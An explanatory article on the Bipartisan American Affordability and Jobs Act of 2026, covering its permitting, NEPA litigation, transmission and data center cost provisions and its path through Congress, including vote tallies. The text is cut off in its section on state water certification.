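# The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and the charge that it bails out the AI industry

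## What is the Act, and what is the dispute about?

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 ("the Act", often shortened to BAAJA) is a United States federal law that changes how federal agencies approve energy and infrastructure projects, how regions plan their long-distance power lines, and what data centers pay to use those lines. President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026, after months of negotiation between the parties. People still disagree about whether it serves the public, the AI industry, or both.

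The harshest charge appeared in the magazine The Nation a week before the House voted. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) called the bill a covert bailout, meaning one that helps struggling firms through looser rules and similar favors instead of cash. They conceded that nothing in the bill's text makes taxpayers pay to rescue AI companies, but argued that it can be a bailout without doing so.

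The bill's four Senate sponsors, two from each party, gave the opposite account in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). They argued that faster approvals would bring cheaper energy and more jobs. Data centers would have to pay all the transmission costs associated with them, which Martin Heinrich said would keep American families from paying those costs.

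Both accounts could be partly true. A law can make gas plants and power lines easier to build, which data center developers want, and also make those developers pay a larger share of the cost. In *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’* (Chow, 2026), environmentalists objected that the bill would ease the construction of gas-powered data centers. That objection doesn't depend on the state of AI companies' finances. Calling the bill a "bailout" is a stronger charge, because it implies that the companies are in trouble and that the law helps to rescue them.

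### Permits and environmental review

Permitting is how government agencies review and approve a construction project. A federal permit is an agency's formal permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as filling in a wetland or running a power line across public land. A large project often needs several federal permits from agencies with different duties, as well as state and local approvals.

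The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, applies to most of these decisions. It requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, and the depth of the study depends on how serious the effects might be. Agencies exempt in advance some routine kinds of action from detailed study. When an agency is unsure how serious the effects would be, it writes a fairly short environmental assessment to determine whether they could be significant. If not, the agency records that finding and may go ahead. If so, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, a full study that compares the project with alternatives, including not building it. The public can comment on a draft of the statement. Amendments from 2023 limit assessments to one year and 75 pages, and most impact statements to two years and 150 pages.

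Under NEPA, an agency may approve a damaging project so long as it has studied the damage properly. Much of the law's force comes from judicial review, in which a court examines whether an agency's approval was lawful. Opponents of a project can sue, and a judge who finds the study inadequate can cancel the approval or stop construction while the agency redoes the study.

Supporters and opponents of reform often have these same lawsuits in mind. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (Institute for Progress, 2026), an explainer sympathetic to the bill, describes NEPA reviews as burdensome and vulnerable to litigation. Edwards (2026) reported in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation opposed the bill partly because it limits judicial review.

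NEPA requires environmental review only when a project involves a federal permit, federal land or federal money. A data center on private land that buys power from the local utility may involve none of these. The pipeline or long-distance power line that supplies it often does, so a change to NEPA can matter a good deal to data centers even if the law doesn't apply to the buildings themselves.

Three other statutes often bear on the same projects:

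- The Clean Water Act requires a permit to put dredged or fill material into protected waters, including many wetlands, and lets states check whether a federally approved project will meet their water quality standards.
- Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency must consult federal wildlife officials to make sure that a project it approves will not jeopardize a protected species.
- The National Historic Preservation Act makes agencies consider a project's effects on historic places and consult state officials and Tribes about them, which is one reason that Tribes had a direct stake in the bill.

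### How the cost of a power line reaches a household

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances between regions and cities, and local distribution wires bring it to the meter.

The federal government and the states split authority over this system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate power transmission and gas pipelines and oversees wholesale electricity prices. States mostly decide where plants and power lines may go, and state commissions set the retail rates of most utilities. Utilities own most of the wires and bill customers. In much of the country, regional organizations run the transmission network for many utilities and plan its growth under FERC's supervision. Most of Texas has its own grid, which FERC mostly does not regulate.

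The company that builds a new transmission line recovers the cost over decades, plus a return for its investors, through rates regulated by FERC. Those rates divide the yearly cost among the utilities that use the network, often according to each one's share of demand at the busiest hours. Each utility then passes its share on to its customers. State regulators decide in most cases what each kind of customer pays, as the power consultancy Grid Strategies notes in the first volume of its work on federal transmission pricing. The households and businesses whose bills pay for the grid are called ratepayers.

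A very large new customer can raise or lower everyone else's electricity bills, depending on how much it costs to connect. Suppose a regional network costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 megawatts of demand, so customers pay $100,000 per megawatt. A new data center adds 500 megawatts. If connecting it requires $20 million a year in new lines, the total of $1.02 billion is spread over 10,500 megawatts, and existing customers together save about $29 million a year. If the lines cost $120 million a year, existing customers pay about $67 million more than before, while the data center pays about $53 million. Under this kind of averaging, other ratepayers subsidize the data center whenever the new lines cost more than $50 million a year.

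A large load is a customer, such as a big data center, that uses enough electricity to need its own grid rules. The threshold varies. A House bill described by Quartz (2026) would have had state regulators consider a standard for customers drawing 100 megawatts or more, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes.

Many states have already written special rates for these customers. In a Grid Strategies survey, the typical terms include contracts of 10 to 20 years, charges for leaving early, and collateral. The rates often also set a minimum bill at 80–90% of the power that the customer reserved, even if it uses less. These terms protect other ratepayers if a utility builds for a data center that never opens or soon closes. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (2026) describes such state rates as likely to remain the main way to make data center companies' promises enforceable.

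State regulators cannot fully control who pays for transmission, however. They divide up costs that reach them through rates FERC regulates. If those rates have already spread the cost of a data center's upgrades across a region, one state's commission cannot undo that for households in another. Federal intervention also brings FERC closer to decisions about individual customers that states regard as theirs. Latitude Media raised that problem with the GRID Savings Act, Heinrich's earlier Senate proposal on very large electricity users.

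### Why data centers made electricity a political issue

Data centers predate the AI boom, but AI has greatly increased their electricity use. Training and running large models takes many thousands of specialized chips, which draw power day and night. American electricity demand had barely grown for well over a decade before the boom, and utilities had planned for little growth. A developer can build a data center in a couple of years, while a major transmission line can take ten. In places that attract many data centers, demand therefore rises before utilities have the equipment to meet it.

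National figures on data centers' electricity use lag behind construction. The Department of Energy estimate that Edwards cites put data centers at about 4.4% of US electricity use in 2023 and projected a share of 6.7–12% by 2028. In June 2026 a laboratory of the same department said data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, according to the headline of a news report cited in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID SAVINGS ACT* summary. The top of the 2028 range is nearly twice the bottom, and utilities and regulators have to use forecasts like these to approve equipment that lasts for decades.

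Electricity prices were also rising. In a July 21, 2026 speech promoting her own legislation, Castor (2026), a Democratic representative from Florida, said electric bills had risen by an average of more than 18% over the previous year and a half. She did not attribute the increase to data centers, but warned that they "could send bills soaring even higher" by triggering upgrades that everyone would pay for. AI's share of the increase so far probably differs a lot from region to region.

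Edwards reported that data centers became a significant issue in races and ballot measures across the country in the November 2026 midterms, with residents objecting to noise and water use as well as their utility bills. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* that officials in Virginia worried the Act would add to the data center building boom and raise utility costs, a concern Senator Tim Kaine shared. Virginia's Loudoun County has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers.

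Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, committing to cover the energy costs of their own data centers. Patel (2026) reported in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that by July, worry about shifting those costs onto other customers had spread among state regulators, consumer advocates and members of both parties. In September the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, a separate bill that Castor was promoting (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*).

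A margin like that suggests that almost nobody in Congress wanted to defend making households pay for data centers' power lines. The "fair share" that sponsors of the larger bill promised was therefore already a popular position, and the biggest AI companies had accepted it in principle. The harder questions were whether the bill's charges would work in practice and whether the accompanying permitting changes were worth having.

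### The main parts of the Act

The bill the Senate took up ran to nearly 500 pages, and the Institute for Progress sorted the September version into 12 topics. Several of them, including geothermal energy, mining and hydropower, are only loosely connected to data centers. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026) called the bill potentially the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. Three parts of the bill matter most to the argument over AI.

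**Environmental review and lawsuits.** The Act narrows and speeds up federal reviews. The White House counted changes to four environmental statutes, including the historic preservation and endangered species laws (EconoTimes, *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law*, 2026). The Act also limits federal courts' power to halt projects, even ones that violate certain laws, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). Other provisions make it harder for agencies to revoke permits. The sponsors described this as certainty for energy projects generally, which would include wind farms and pipelines whose energy source a president dislikes.

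**Transmission.** Regional grid organizations must now plan new lines and new power plant connections together, at least every two years. The Act also widens FERC's "backstop" authority to approve the route of an interstate line when a state has not done so. Until now FERC could use that authority only inside corridors that the Department of Energy had designated, but Orrick notes that it will extend beyond them. This part of the Act has the broadest support. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups that fought the bill consider its grid reforms vital to US climate goals. New lines carry wind and solar power to cities and power of any kind to data centers.

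**Data center charges.** The Act creates a category of customer, the "computational load", that includes AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Eligible customers in this category must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), and the law limits how far those costs can shift to anyone else. Edwards, drawing on a fact sheet from Heinrich, wrote that large data centers would have to cover their electricity costs as well as the grid upgrades they need, but Orrick describes the signed law's protection for ratepayers in terms of transmission service alone. The scope of the duty also depends on which customers are "eligible" and which costs are "assigned" to them. FERC has 90 days to propose the rules for sharing these costs, so the first draft is due around the beginning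 of March 2027.

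## How did the bill become law?

The Act grew out of a narrower House bill. On December 18, 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have limited NEPA reviews and given opponents less time to sue, according to the Associated Press' *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews*. The vote was 221–196, with 11 Democrats in favor. The lead sponsors were Bruce Westerman, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, and Jared Golden, a Democrat from Maine.

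Passing a permitting law was harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, a step called cloture. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from the Democratic side. Democrats wanted more than the SPEED Act offered, above all new power lines and some protection for wind and solar projects that the Trump administration was obstructing.

Four senators worked on a broader bill. Mike Lee of Utah and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico were the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which handles power lines and much federal land. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island held the same positions on the Environment and Public Works Committee, which handles the main environmental statutes. The talks broke down within days of the SPEED Act's passage, when Heinrich and Whitehouse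 walked away after the Interior Department suspended the leases of five offshore wind projects. The two senators returned to the talks in 2026. The final bill made permits harder to revoke. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) described this as a priority for renewable energy groups and for Democrats angry at the administration's barriers.

Capito introduced the resulting 417-page bill on September 30, 2026, with the other three as cosponsors. The official entry, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), lists it as S. 5653 and records its referral to Lee's committee. In The Farmer's Exchange's *Senate Permitting Bill Needs Some Additional Protections* (2026), three American Farm Bureau Federation analysts called it the most comprehensive permitting package Congress had considered in years.

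On the same day, the Senate declined to take up H.R. 9340, a separate House bill on who should pay for grid upgrades that serve very large customers. The vote was 57 to 43 in favor, three short of the 60 needed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026). After that, the permitting package was the most likely way to get a charge on data centers through the Senate before the end of the year.

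The Senate then held no roll-call votes for almost six weeks while members campaigned. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3. On Saturday, November 7, the sponsors released a manager's amendment, a package of changes from the senators steering the bill. According to *Permitting bill advances in Senate, but election results cast doubt* (DiGangi, 2026), the amendment was meant to address complaints about consultation with Tribes and about FERC's authority, but Democrats in both chambers still wanted more changes. President Trump endorsed the bill on Sunday, writing that it would "codify our America First Energy Agenda". The Senate returned on Monday, and its first recorded vote was on whether to take up the bill.

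### Why the law has a tax bill's number

The Senate never voted on S. 5653 itself. Instead, it took up H.R. 2347, the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act, and replaced its text with the permitting package. The original H.R. 2347 would have exempted from income tax the damages people receive over sexual acts or contact. Official records kept the old name, so *Roll Call 332* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists the final House vote as a vote on the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act.

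Congress often uses an unrelated bill in this way. H.R. 2347 was a convenient choice because the House had already passed it and it was ready for the Senate floor, while S. 5653 had gone to a committee. It was also a tax bill that had started in the House, where the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start. The House can refuse to consider a Senate bill that breaks this rule. Using a House bill removes that risk for a large package that affects the federal budget.

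The choice also simplified the last step because the House had already passed H.R. 2347 and only had to accept the Senate's amendment. House rules normally guarantee the minority party one motion to send a bill back to committee just before passage, but not before a vote to accept a Senate amendment.

### Nine votes in 23 days

| Date (2026) | Question | Result | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Senate: end debate on taking up the bill | 73–25 | 60 votes |
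| November 10 | Senate: take up the bill | 62–21 | majority |
| November 16 | Senate: end debate on the permitting text | 70–27 | 60 votes |
| November 18 | Senate: waive budget rules | 70–26 | 60 votes |
| November 18 | Senate: adopt the permitting text | 69–27 | majority |
| November 18 | Senate: end debate on the bill | 65–31 | 60 votes |
| November 19 | Senate: pass the bill | 62–33 | majority |
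| December 1 | House: set the terms of debate | 213–210 | majority |
| December 1 | House: accept the Senate's text | 249–176 | majority |

News reports differ on how many Democrats voted for the bill in the Senate. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press story, counted 15. Henderson (2026), in *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*, counted 14. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026), lists 14: Coons, Fetterman, Gallego, Heinrich, Hickenlooper, Klobuchar, Peters, Reed, Rosen, Schatz, Schumer, Slotkin, Warner and Whitehouse. The fifteenth is presumably Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The other 47 yes votes came from Republicans. Thirty Democrats voted no, along with the independent Bernie Sanders and two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike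 Rounds of South Dakota.

Between November 9 and November 19, the bill's yes votes fell from 73 to 62 and the no votes rose by eight. Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026) compares the roll calls and identifies the eight senators who switched. Hawley and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, had switched by November 16. Six more Democrats voted to end debate that day and then voted against the bill on the 19th: Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand, Andy Kim, Jon Ossoff, Jeanne Shaheen and Raphael Warnock. Absences explain the other three lost yes votes. Five senators missed the final vote, compared with two on November 9, and four of the five were Republicans, so the drop in yes votes somewhat overstates the loss of support.

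A vote to take up a bill is also a weaker commitment than a vote to pass it. Some senators vote to start the debate because they expect a chance to win changes on the floor. Warnock explained his no vote in roughly these terms. He supported permitting reform but wanted stronger safeguards for air and water and more local say over data centers, and the amendments he had hoped for never got a vote. Cortez Masto, who had helped write parts of the bill, voted no because she thought its historic preservation changes undermined Tribal sovereignty and consultation, and because the sponsors had refused to remove that section.

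Bommarito Consulting cautions that a changed vote does not by itself establish a motive, and the other five Democrats may have had different reasons. The rules may have made it easier for them to switch. Once the Senate had ended debate on November 18, with five votes to spare, the bill needed only a simple majority, so a senator could vote against it without putting it in danger.

The two Republican opponents objected on behalf of landowners. Northern Plains News (2026) reported in *Rounds casts only Republican vote against advancing permitting reform bill* that Rounds was the only Republican to vote no on November 9. South Dakota's other senator, Majority Leader John Thune, supported the bill. Hawley said the bill favored data centers and industry over farmers and threatened to take farmers' land. He complained that the Senate never voted on the four protections for landowners he had proposed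 on November 11.

The bill's expansion of FERC's backstop authority helps explain their objection. The Farm Bureau analysts point out that farmers and ranchers own much of the land that new lines will cross. When FERC uses that authority to approve a line, federal law lets the developer ask a court to condemn private land along the route, forcing the owner to sell at a price the court considers fair. Allowing FERC to approve more lines therefore exposes more landowners to federal condemnation. In the House, Kansas Republican Derek Schmidt gave the same reason for his no vote, according to Hays Post's *One Kan. lawmaker voted against sweeping energy and jobs bill* (2026).

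### The complaint about process

Critics also objected to how Congress handled the bill. Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, complained that the Senate was rushing it through a lame-duck session without public hearings or enough debate. A lame-duck session is the period after an election when outgoing members can still pass laws. Republicans had just lost both chambers but kept control of the agenda until January 3, 2027.

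The timing partly supports the complaint. The sponsors introduced their text on the Senate's last day of votes before the election and released the revised version two days before the first vote on it. The Senate passed the bill 50 days after Capito introduced it, and most of those days fell in the campaign recess. But some of the bill's ideas were not new. Schmidt said that several earlier bills, which he had supported and the House had passed, became "building blocks" for the final one. He added that the transmission provisions he objected to were new and came from the Senate. The House had therefore already debated some of the permitting changes but had much less time to study the expanded federal role in power lines.

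The sharpest fight was over amendments. Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, Oregon's two Democratic senators, delayed the final vote for part of the week while they pressed for votes on their amendments. One would have banned data centers on public lands. Another would have stopped the Trump administration from canceling clean energy grants for "purely political purposes", a phrase quoted by ABC News.

In his *Sen. Merkley Statement on Senate Permitting Legislation* (2026), published on the day of the first vote, Senator Jeff Merkley accepted the bill's main aims, saying that the country needed more transmission to carry wind and solar power and that data centers should pay their fair share. He objected that the bill would also promote fossil fuels, which he thought would cancel out the climate benefit. The data center amendment would have gone beyond the question of cost by restricting where developers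 could build.

The Senate voted on neither proposal. Senators usually vote on amendments to a large bill under an agreement that all of them must accept, so one objection can block the whole list. Bommarito Consulting found that the Senate's floor log for November 19 recorded objections to such a proposed agreement and to a late package of further changes. ABC News attributes the failure of Merkley's effort to the Republican majority. Merkley accused the sponsors of breaking a promise of "a robust amendment process". Without a vote, it is hard to know how many senators would have supported keeping data centers off public land.

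Hawley made much the same complaint, though he wanted very different amendments. The sponsors had a practical reason to resist both. They had built the bill as a bargain between the parties, and a popular amendment from one side could have driven away votes they needed from the other. But senators who opposed an amendment for that reason could have voted it down.

### Why supporters did not wait for the new Congress

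Merkley, Wyden and several other Democrats argued that the party should wait until January, when it would control both chambers, and write a bill that did more for clean energy and less for oil and gas. Warnock said he thought the next Congress could negotiate something better. Waiting would have meant starting again, because any bill that has not passed both chambers dies when a Congress ends.

Democratic supporters replied that Trump would still be president. Geman reported that several of them thought it politically impossible to alter the bill and still get him to sign it. Democrats would control the agenda in 2027 but would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump had praised the November text for speeding up pipelines, mines and power plants. He would have had much less reason to sign a bill without those parts.

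This seems a strong argument against expecting a much greener law before 2029. It is a weaker argument against expecting the more modest changes that Warnock and Cortez Masto wanted, because Trump was eager for a law and might have accepted some of them to get it. The answer also depends on how bad the existing rules were. A Democrat who thought that slow permitting was holding back wind, solar and transmission would see real harm in two more years without a law.

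Opponents thought acting early was the bigger danger. More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker by a group that campaigns for public lands, points out that Trump's agencies will approve projects under the new rules for the next two years, and that later administrations will find those permits very hard to revoke. The rules that protect a wind farm's permit from Trump will also protect a mine's or pipeline's permit from his successor.

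Henderson reported that Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to pass the bill after Thanksgiving, before Republicans lost control of the House.

### The House vote and the signature

The House took up the bill on December 1. It first adopted a rule, the resolution that sets the terms of debate, by 213–210. Members treat rule votes as a test of party loyalty, and according to More Than Just Parks, Golden was the only Democrat to vote yes and Victoria Spartz of Indiana the only Republican to vote no. Debate ended at 4:24 that afternoon, and the House accepted the Senate's text later that day, 249–176. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate.

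The second margin was much wider because 46 Democrats voted for the bill against their leaders' wishes (Williams, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*). Forty-four of them had voted against the rule earlier in the day. The 46 included Castor, who had championed the separate Ratepayer Protection Act, and two former members of the party's House leadership, Steny Hoyer and James Clyburn (Incumbent, 2026, *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)*). The current whip, Katherine Clark, voted no, but the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, had voted yes.

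Republicans voted 202–11 for the bill, and one independent voted yes. If the 46 Democrats who supported the bill had opposed it, it would have failed, 203–222. Republicans chose the timing and limited the amendments, but they could not have passed the bill alone in either chamber.

In *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), Speaker of the House Mike Johnson praised the bill for setting firm deadlines and stopping activists from using the courts to kill projects. He also welcomed its protection against canceling permits "for political reasons", which had been one of the Democrats' main demands. Merkley's amendment would have given clean energy grants similar protection, but the final text left it out.

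Trump signed the bill on Thursday, December 3 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026), 64 days after Capito introduced S. 5653.

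## What does the Act change in environmental reviews and lawsuits?

The Act still requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, as NEPA does now. But it exempts more projects from this requirement and, more importantly, takes away most of a court's power to stop a project whose study was inadequate.

The text that the Senate passed on November 19 is now law, but many published analyses describe the September version, which the November amendment changed in dozens of places. *ENR and EPW Democrats' Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by the Democratic staff of the two Senate committees behind the bill, lists those changes. The Senate's September text puts the NEPA changes in sections 1101 to 1110, water in 1201 to 1205, endangered species in 1301 to 1308, permit protections in 1401 to 1403, and historic preservation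 in 2301 and 2302. Analyses of the final text use the same section numbers for the permit protections.

### Reviews and lawsuits before the Act

The Supreme Court had already weakened NEPA in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had written a 3,600-page impact statement, but an appeals court canceled the approval, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

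The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells and refineries, when it approves the railway between them. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a study covers and in how much detail. It added that a flawed study does not necessarily justify canceling an approval, at least if there is no reason to think a better study would have changed the agency's decision.

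Reviews had also become faster. The median environmental impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, 28% less than in 2020, according to *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter from scholars of energy, environmental and administrative law urging the House to reject the bill. That implies a median of about three years in 2020. The scholars argued that further cuts would gain little speed. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites a much higher White House figure, an average of 4.5 years to review the permits for one energy project.

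Both numbers could be right. A few very slow projects raise an average but barely move a median, and a permitting review includes work outside the impact statement. The two-year limit that Congress set in 2023 can also leave out some of the work. The two years start, at the latest, when the agency determines that a project needs an impact statement, as a speaker explained in the Federalist Society's *Major Changes to Federal Permitting and the National Environmental Policy Act*. Months of preparation can come before that.

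Large energy projects often end up in court. Joule Post cites a July 2025 study by the research group Resources for the Future of solar and wind projects that had completed full impact statements. Opponents had sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others. Some of that 15-month gap probably has other causes, because projects that attract lawsuits also tend to have difficult sites and determined neighbors.

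The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average, according to Joule Post. These were the longest-running cases, since many lawsuits end before they reach an appeals court. They were also all decided before *Seven County*, so agencies would probably win more often today even without the Act.

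### Which projects need a review, and what it covers

A federal permit, federal land or federal money can bring a project under NEPA, but only if the agency's decision counts as a "major federal action". Section 1102 lengthens the list of decisions that don't count, according to *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the September bill by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The November amendment added to the list federally funded broadband lines along routes that an agency has already studied. It also clarified that projects with Transportation Department funding are exempt from review only if the federal share is under $10 million.

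Other projects will fall under new categorical exclusions, which exempt routine actions from detailed study. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, lists examples from a Congressional Research Service analysis, including certain work on natural gas pipelines, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. Johansson cautions that the exclusions do not exempt every pipeline or geothermal plant. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the exclusions for putting new wires on existing power lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines. Such work usually happens on land that an earlier project disturbed, so the case for a light review is fairly good. A long new pipeline across undeveloped country would normally still need a full review.

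Section 1105 gives agencies more ways to avoid writing a study. In the September version, an agency could combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover a single project. It could also rely on a review by a state, a Tribe or another federal program if that review was "functionally equivalent" to NEPA's. In an October 30 memo on the September bill, environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) objected that nothing required those substitute reviews to be adequate. The word "equivalent" seems to set some standard, but an agency would decide what meets it, and judges would defer to the agency.

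For projects that still need a study, the Act mostly writes existing case law into the statute. Section 1101 describes NEPA as a procedure for informing officials and the public about "reasonably foreseeable" effects and says it does not require any particular outcome, as the Supreme Court has held since 1989. Section 1110, as Bookbinder notes, adds *Seven County*'s rule that courts owe agencies substantial deference. This makes the rule harder to undo, because the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedent but cannot simply discard a statute.

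### Deadlines

The 2023 amendments had already limited the time for finishing a study. The September bill also set deadlines for the steps before a study is complete and for the permit decision that follows, and let applicants sue to enforce them.

It backed these deadlines with unusual penalties. If an agency misses a deadline, the senior career managers responsible must spend at least half of each workweek fixing the problem. The agency head may not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency publishes the review and issues every outstanding authorization. Bookbinder doubted that these penalties are constitutional. The November amendment kept the travel ban and clarified that it can apply to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues most wetland permits.

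Agencies have 180 days after the signing, until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their NEPA procedures. Until then, some will apply the new statute under their old procedures.

Deadlines can make an agency work faster or make it write a less thorough study. Before the Act, agencies had a strong reason to be thorough, because a judge might cancel the approval and make them start again. The Act's changes to lawsuits remove most of that risk.

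### Who can sue, and what a court can do

The Act gives opponents 150 days to challenge a NEPA review in court. They used to have up to six years under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies. Joule Post calls this the sharpest change in the law, but Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, thought it was less of a problem than it looked. People who have followed a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue, and they usually sue quickly anyway, since a lawsuit is most useful before construction starts. Congress had also already shortened the limit for some projects, including federally funded highways, whose opponents have had 150 days since 2012.

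Joule Post reports that the new limit covers every lawsuit filed on or after December 3, 2026. If courts apply that literally, it is already too late to sue over unchallenged projects that agencies approved before July 6, 2026.

Under the Act, a plaintiff may sue only over issues they raised in their own comment during the public comment period. Under the old rules, a plaintiff could rely on a point that anyone had raised, because the agency had already had a chance to respond to it. Bookbinder describes a scenario in which one person raises a problem and another does not, perhaps because it seemed minor at the time. If the agency's response shows that the problem is serious but the first person doesn't sue, the second cannot. Large environmental groups can adapt by commenting on everything, but a rancher or a small town without a lawyer is more likely to lose the right to sue. The rule applies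 only to projects whose comment period falls after the signing.

The Act also requires plaintiffs to show "direct harm", a phrase it does not define. The Constitution already requires an actual or imminent injury, and Bookbinder worried that judges would use the added requirement to turn away more plaintiffs.

Most NEPA cases will start in the federal court of appeals for the region where the project is, skipping the district court. The November amendment sends cases about agency regulations, projects with no physical location and projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act to the appeals court in Washington, D.C.

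If a court finds an environmental study inadequate, it can no longer cancel the project's approval or halt construction for that reason. It can only send the study back to the agency for correction, and the approval stays in force in the meantime. Judges also cannot issue a preliminary injunction, which pauses a project while a case continues, on the basis of a NEPA violation alone.

A plaintiff can still seek to stop a project for breaking another law. The September bill made this harder too, by requiring a "substantial likelihood" of winning before a judge could grant a preliminary injunction, where the usual test requires only a likelihood. But lawyers at Arnold & Porter, hired by C2ES Action (2026) to analyze the Senate-passed text, concluded that, with some exceptions, it does not significantly change what courts can order under those other laws. C2ES Action, a climate advocacy group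 that had strongly supported the bill, sent the lawyers' memo to the committee leaders in both chambers three days before the House vote.

### Canceling a permit after approval

A later administration can also revoke a federal permit. NEPA's text does not address whether agencies can revoke an approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. A developer that lost a permit could sue, and a judge would ask whether the agency had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. Even if the developer won, it could lose a construction season or its financing while waiting for the ruling.

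Section 1401 now bars agencies from changing or revoking a permit in ways that would prevent a project from being built or running at normal capacity. The exceptions include court orders, certain harms to human health or the environment, and action taken "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". A project qualifies for this protection only once it has every federal permit it needs. An administration that wants to stop a wind farm can therefore still try to withhold the last permit, although section 1403 addresses unreasonable delays.

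The September version alarmed Bookbinder more than anything else in the bill. He read it as freezing the terms of every federal permit forever and making it nearly impossible to enforce any federal law against a project with a permit. The November amendment addressed part of his concern by adding health and environmental harm to the exceptions, protecting "normal" instead of "full" operation, clarifying the exception for applicable laws, and dropping a demanding standard of proof.

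Seventeen state attorneys general sent the Senate a second letter on November 9. *Caution, Work in Progress* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, describes it as a call for more revisions. The attorneys general worried that future administrations would have to keep unlawful permits that no court had reviewed. The 150-day limit makes that more likely, because an unlawful permit that nobody challenges in time could become both safe from lawsuits and hard for the agency to withdraw.

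Arnold & Porter thought this fear was exaggerated. The firm argued that the exception for applicable laws and regulations covers general rules, such as a new pollution standard. It also argued that ordinary enforcement mostly falls outside the ban because it does not revoke or modify a permit. Three days earlier, the law scholars had written about the same text and expected some projects to escape future pollution controls.

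If the exception is broad enough to let a future administration tighten pollution rules on a gas plant, an administration hostile to wind power might also use it against a wind farm. When the Interior Department suspended five offshore wind leases in December 2025, it cited national security and claimed legal authority to act. A court could distinguish general rules from actions aimed at one project, which seems to be what Arnold & Porter had in mind. Until courts rule on the exception, neither wind developers nor environmentalists can be sure how much the section protects.

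Section 1402 addresses administrations that repeatedly reject one kind of project. The law scholars warned that if agencies began to reject a kind of project much more often, taxpayers could have to repay its developers at least half, and possibly all, of what they spent on construction. Their warning leaves out some of the limits in the November amendment. Developers must show that the agency denied permits in bad faith, and the government can rebut the evidence by giving a lawful reason for the pattern. The amendment also compares rejections with the previous ten years instead of five. The potential payments are still large and could make officials hesitate to turn down a bad project.

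### Water, wildlife and historic places

**State water certification.** If a project that needs a federal permit might pollute a state's waters, section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets the state block the permit by refusing to certify the project. New York refused to certify the Constitution gas pipeline in 2016, and the developers shelved it four years later.

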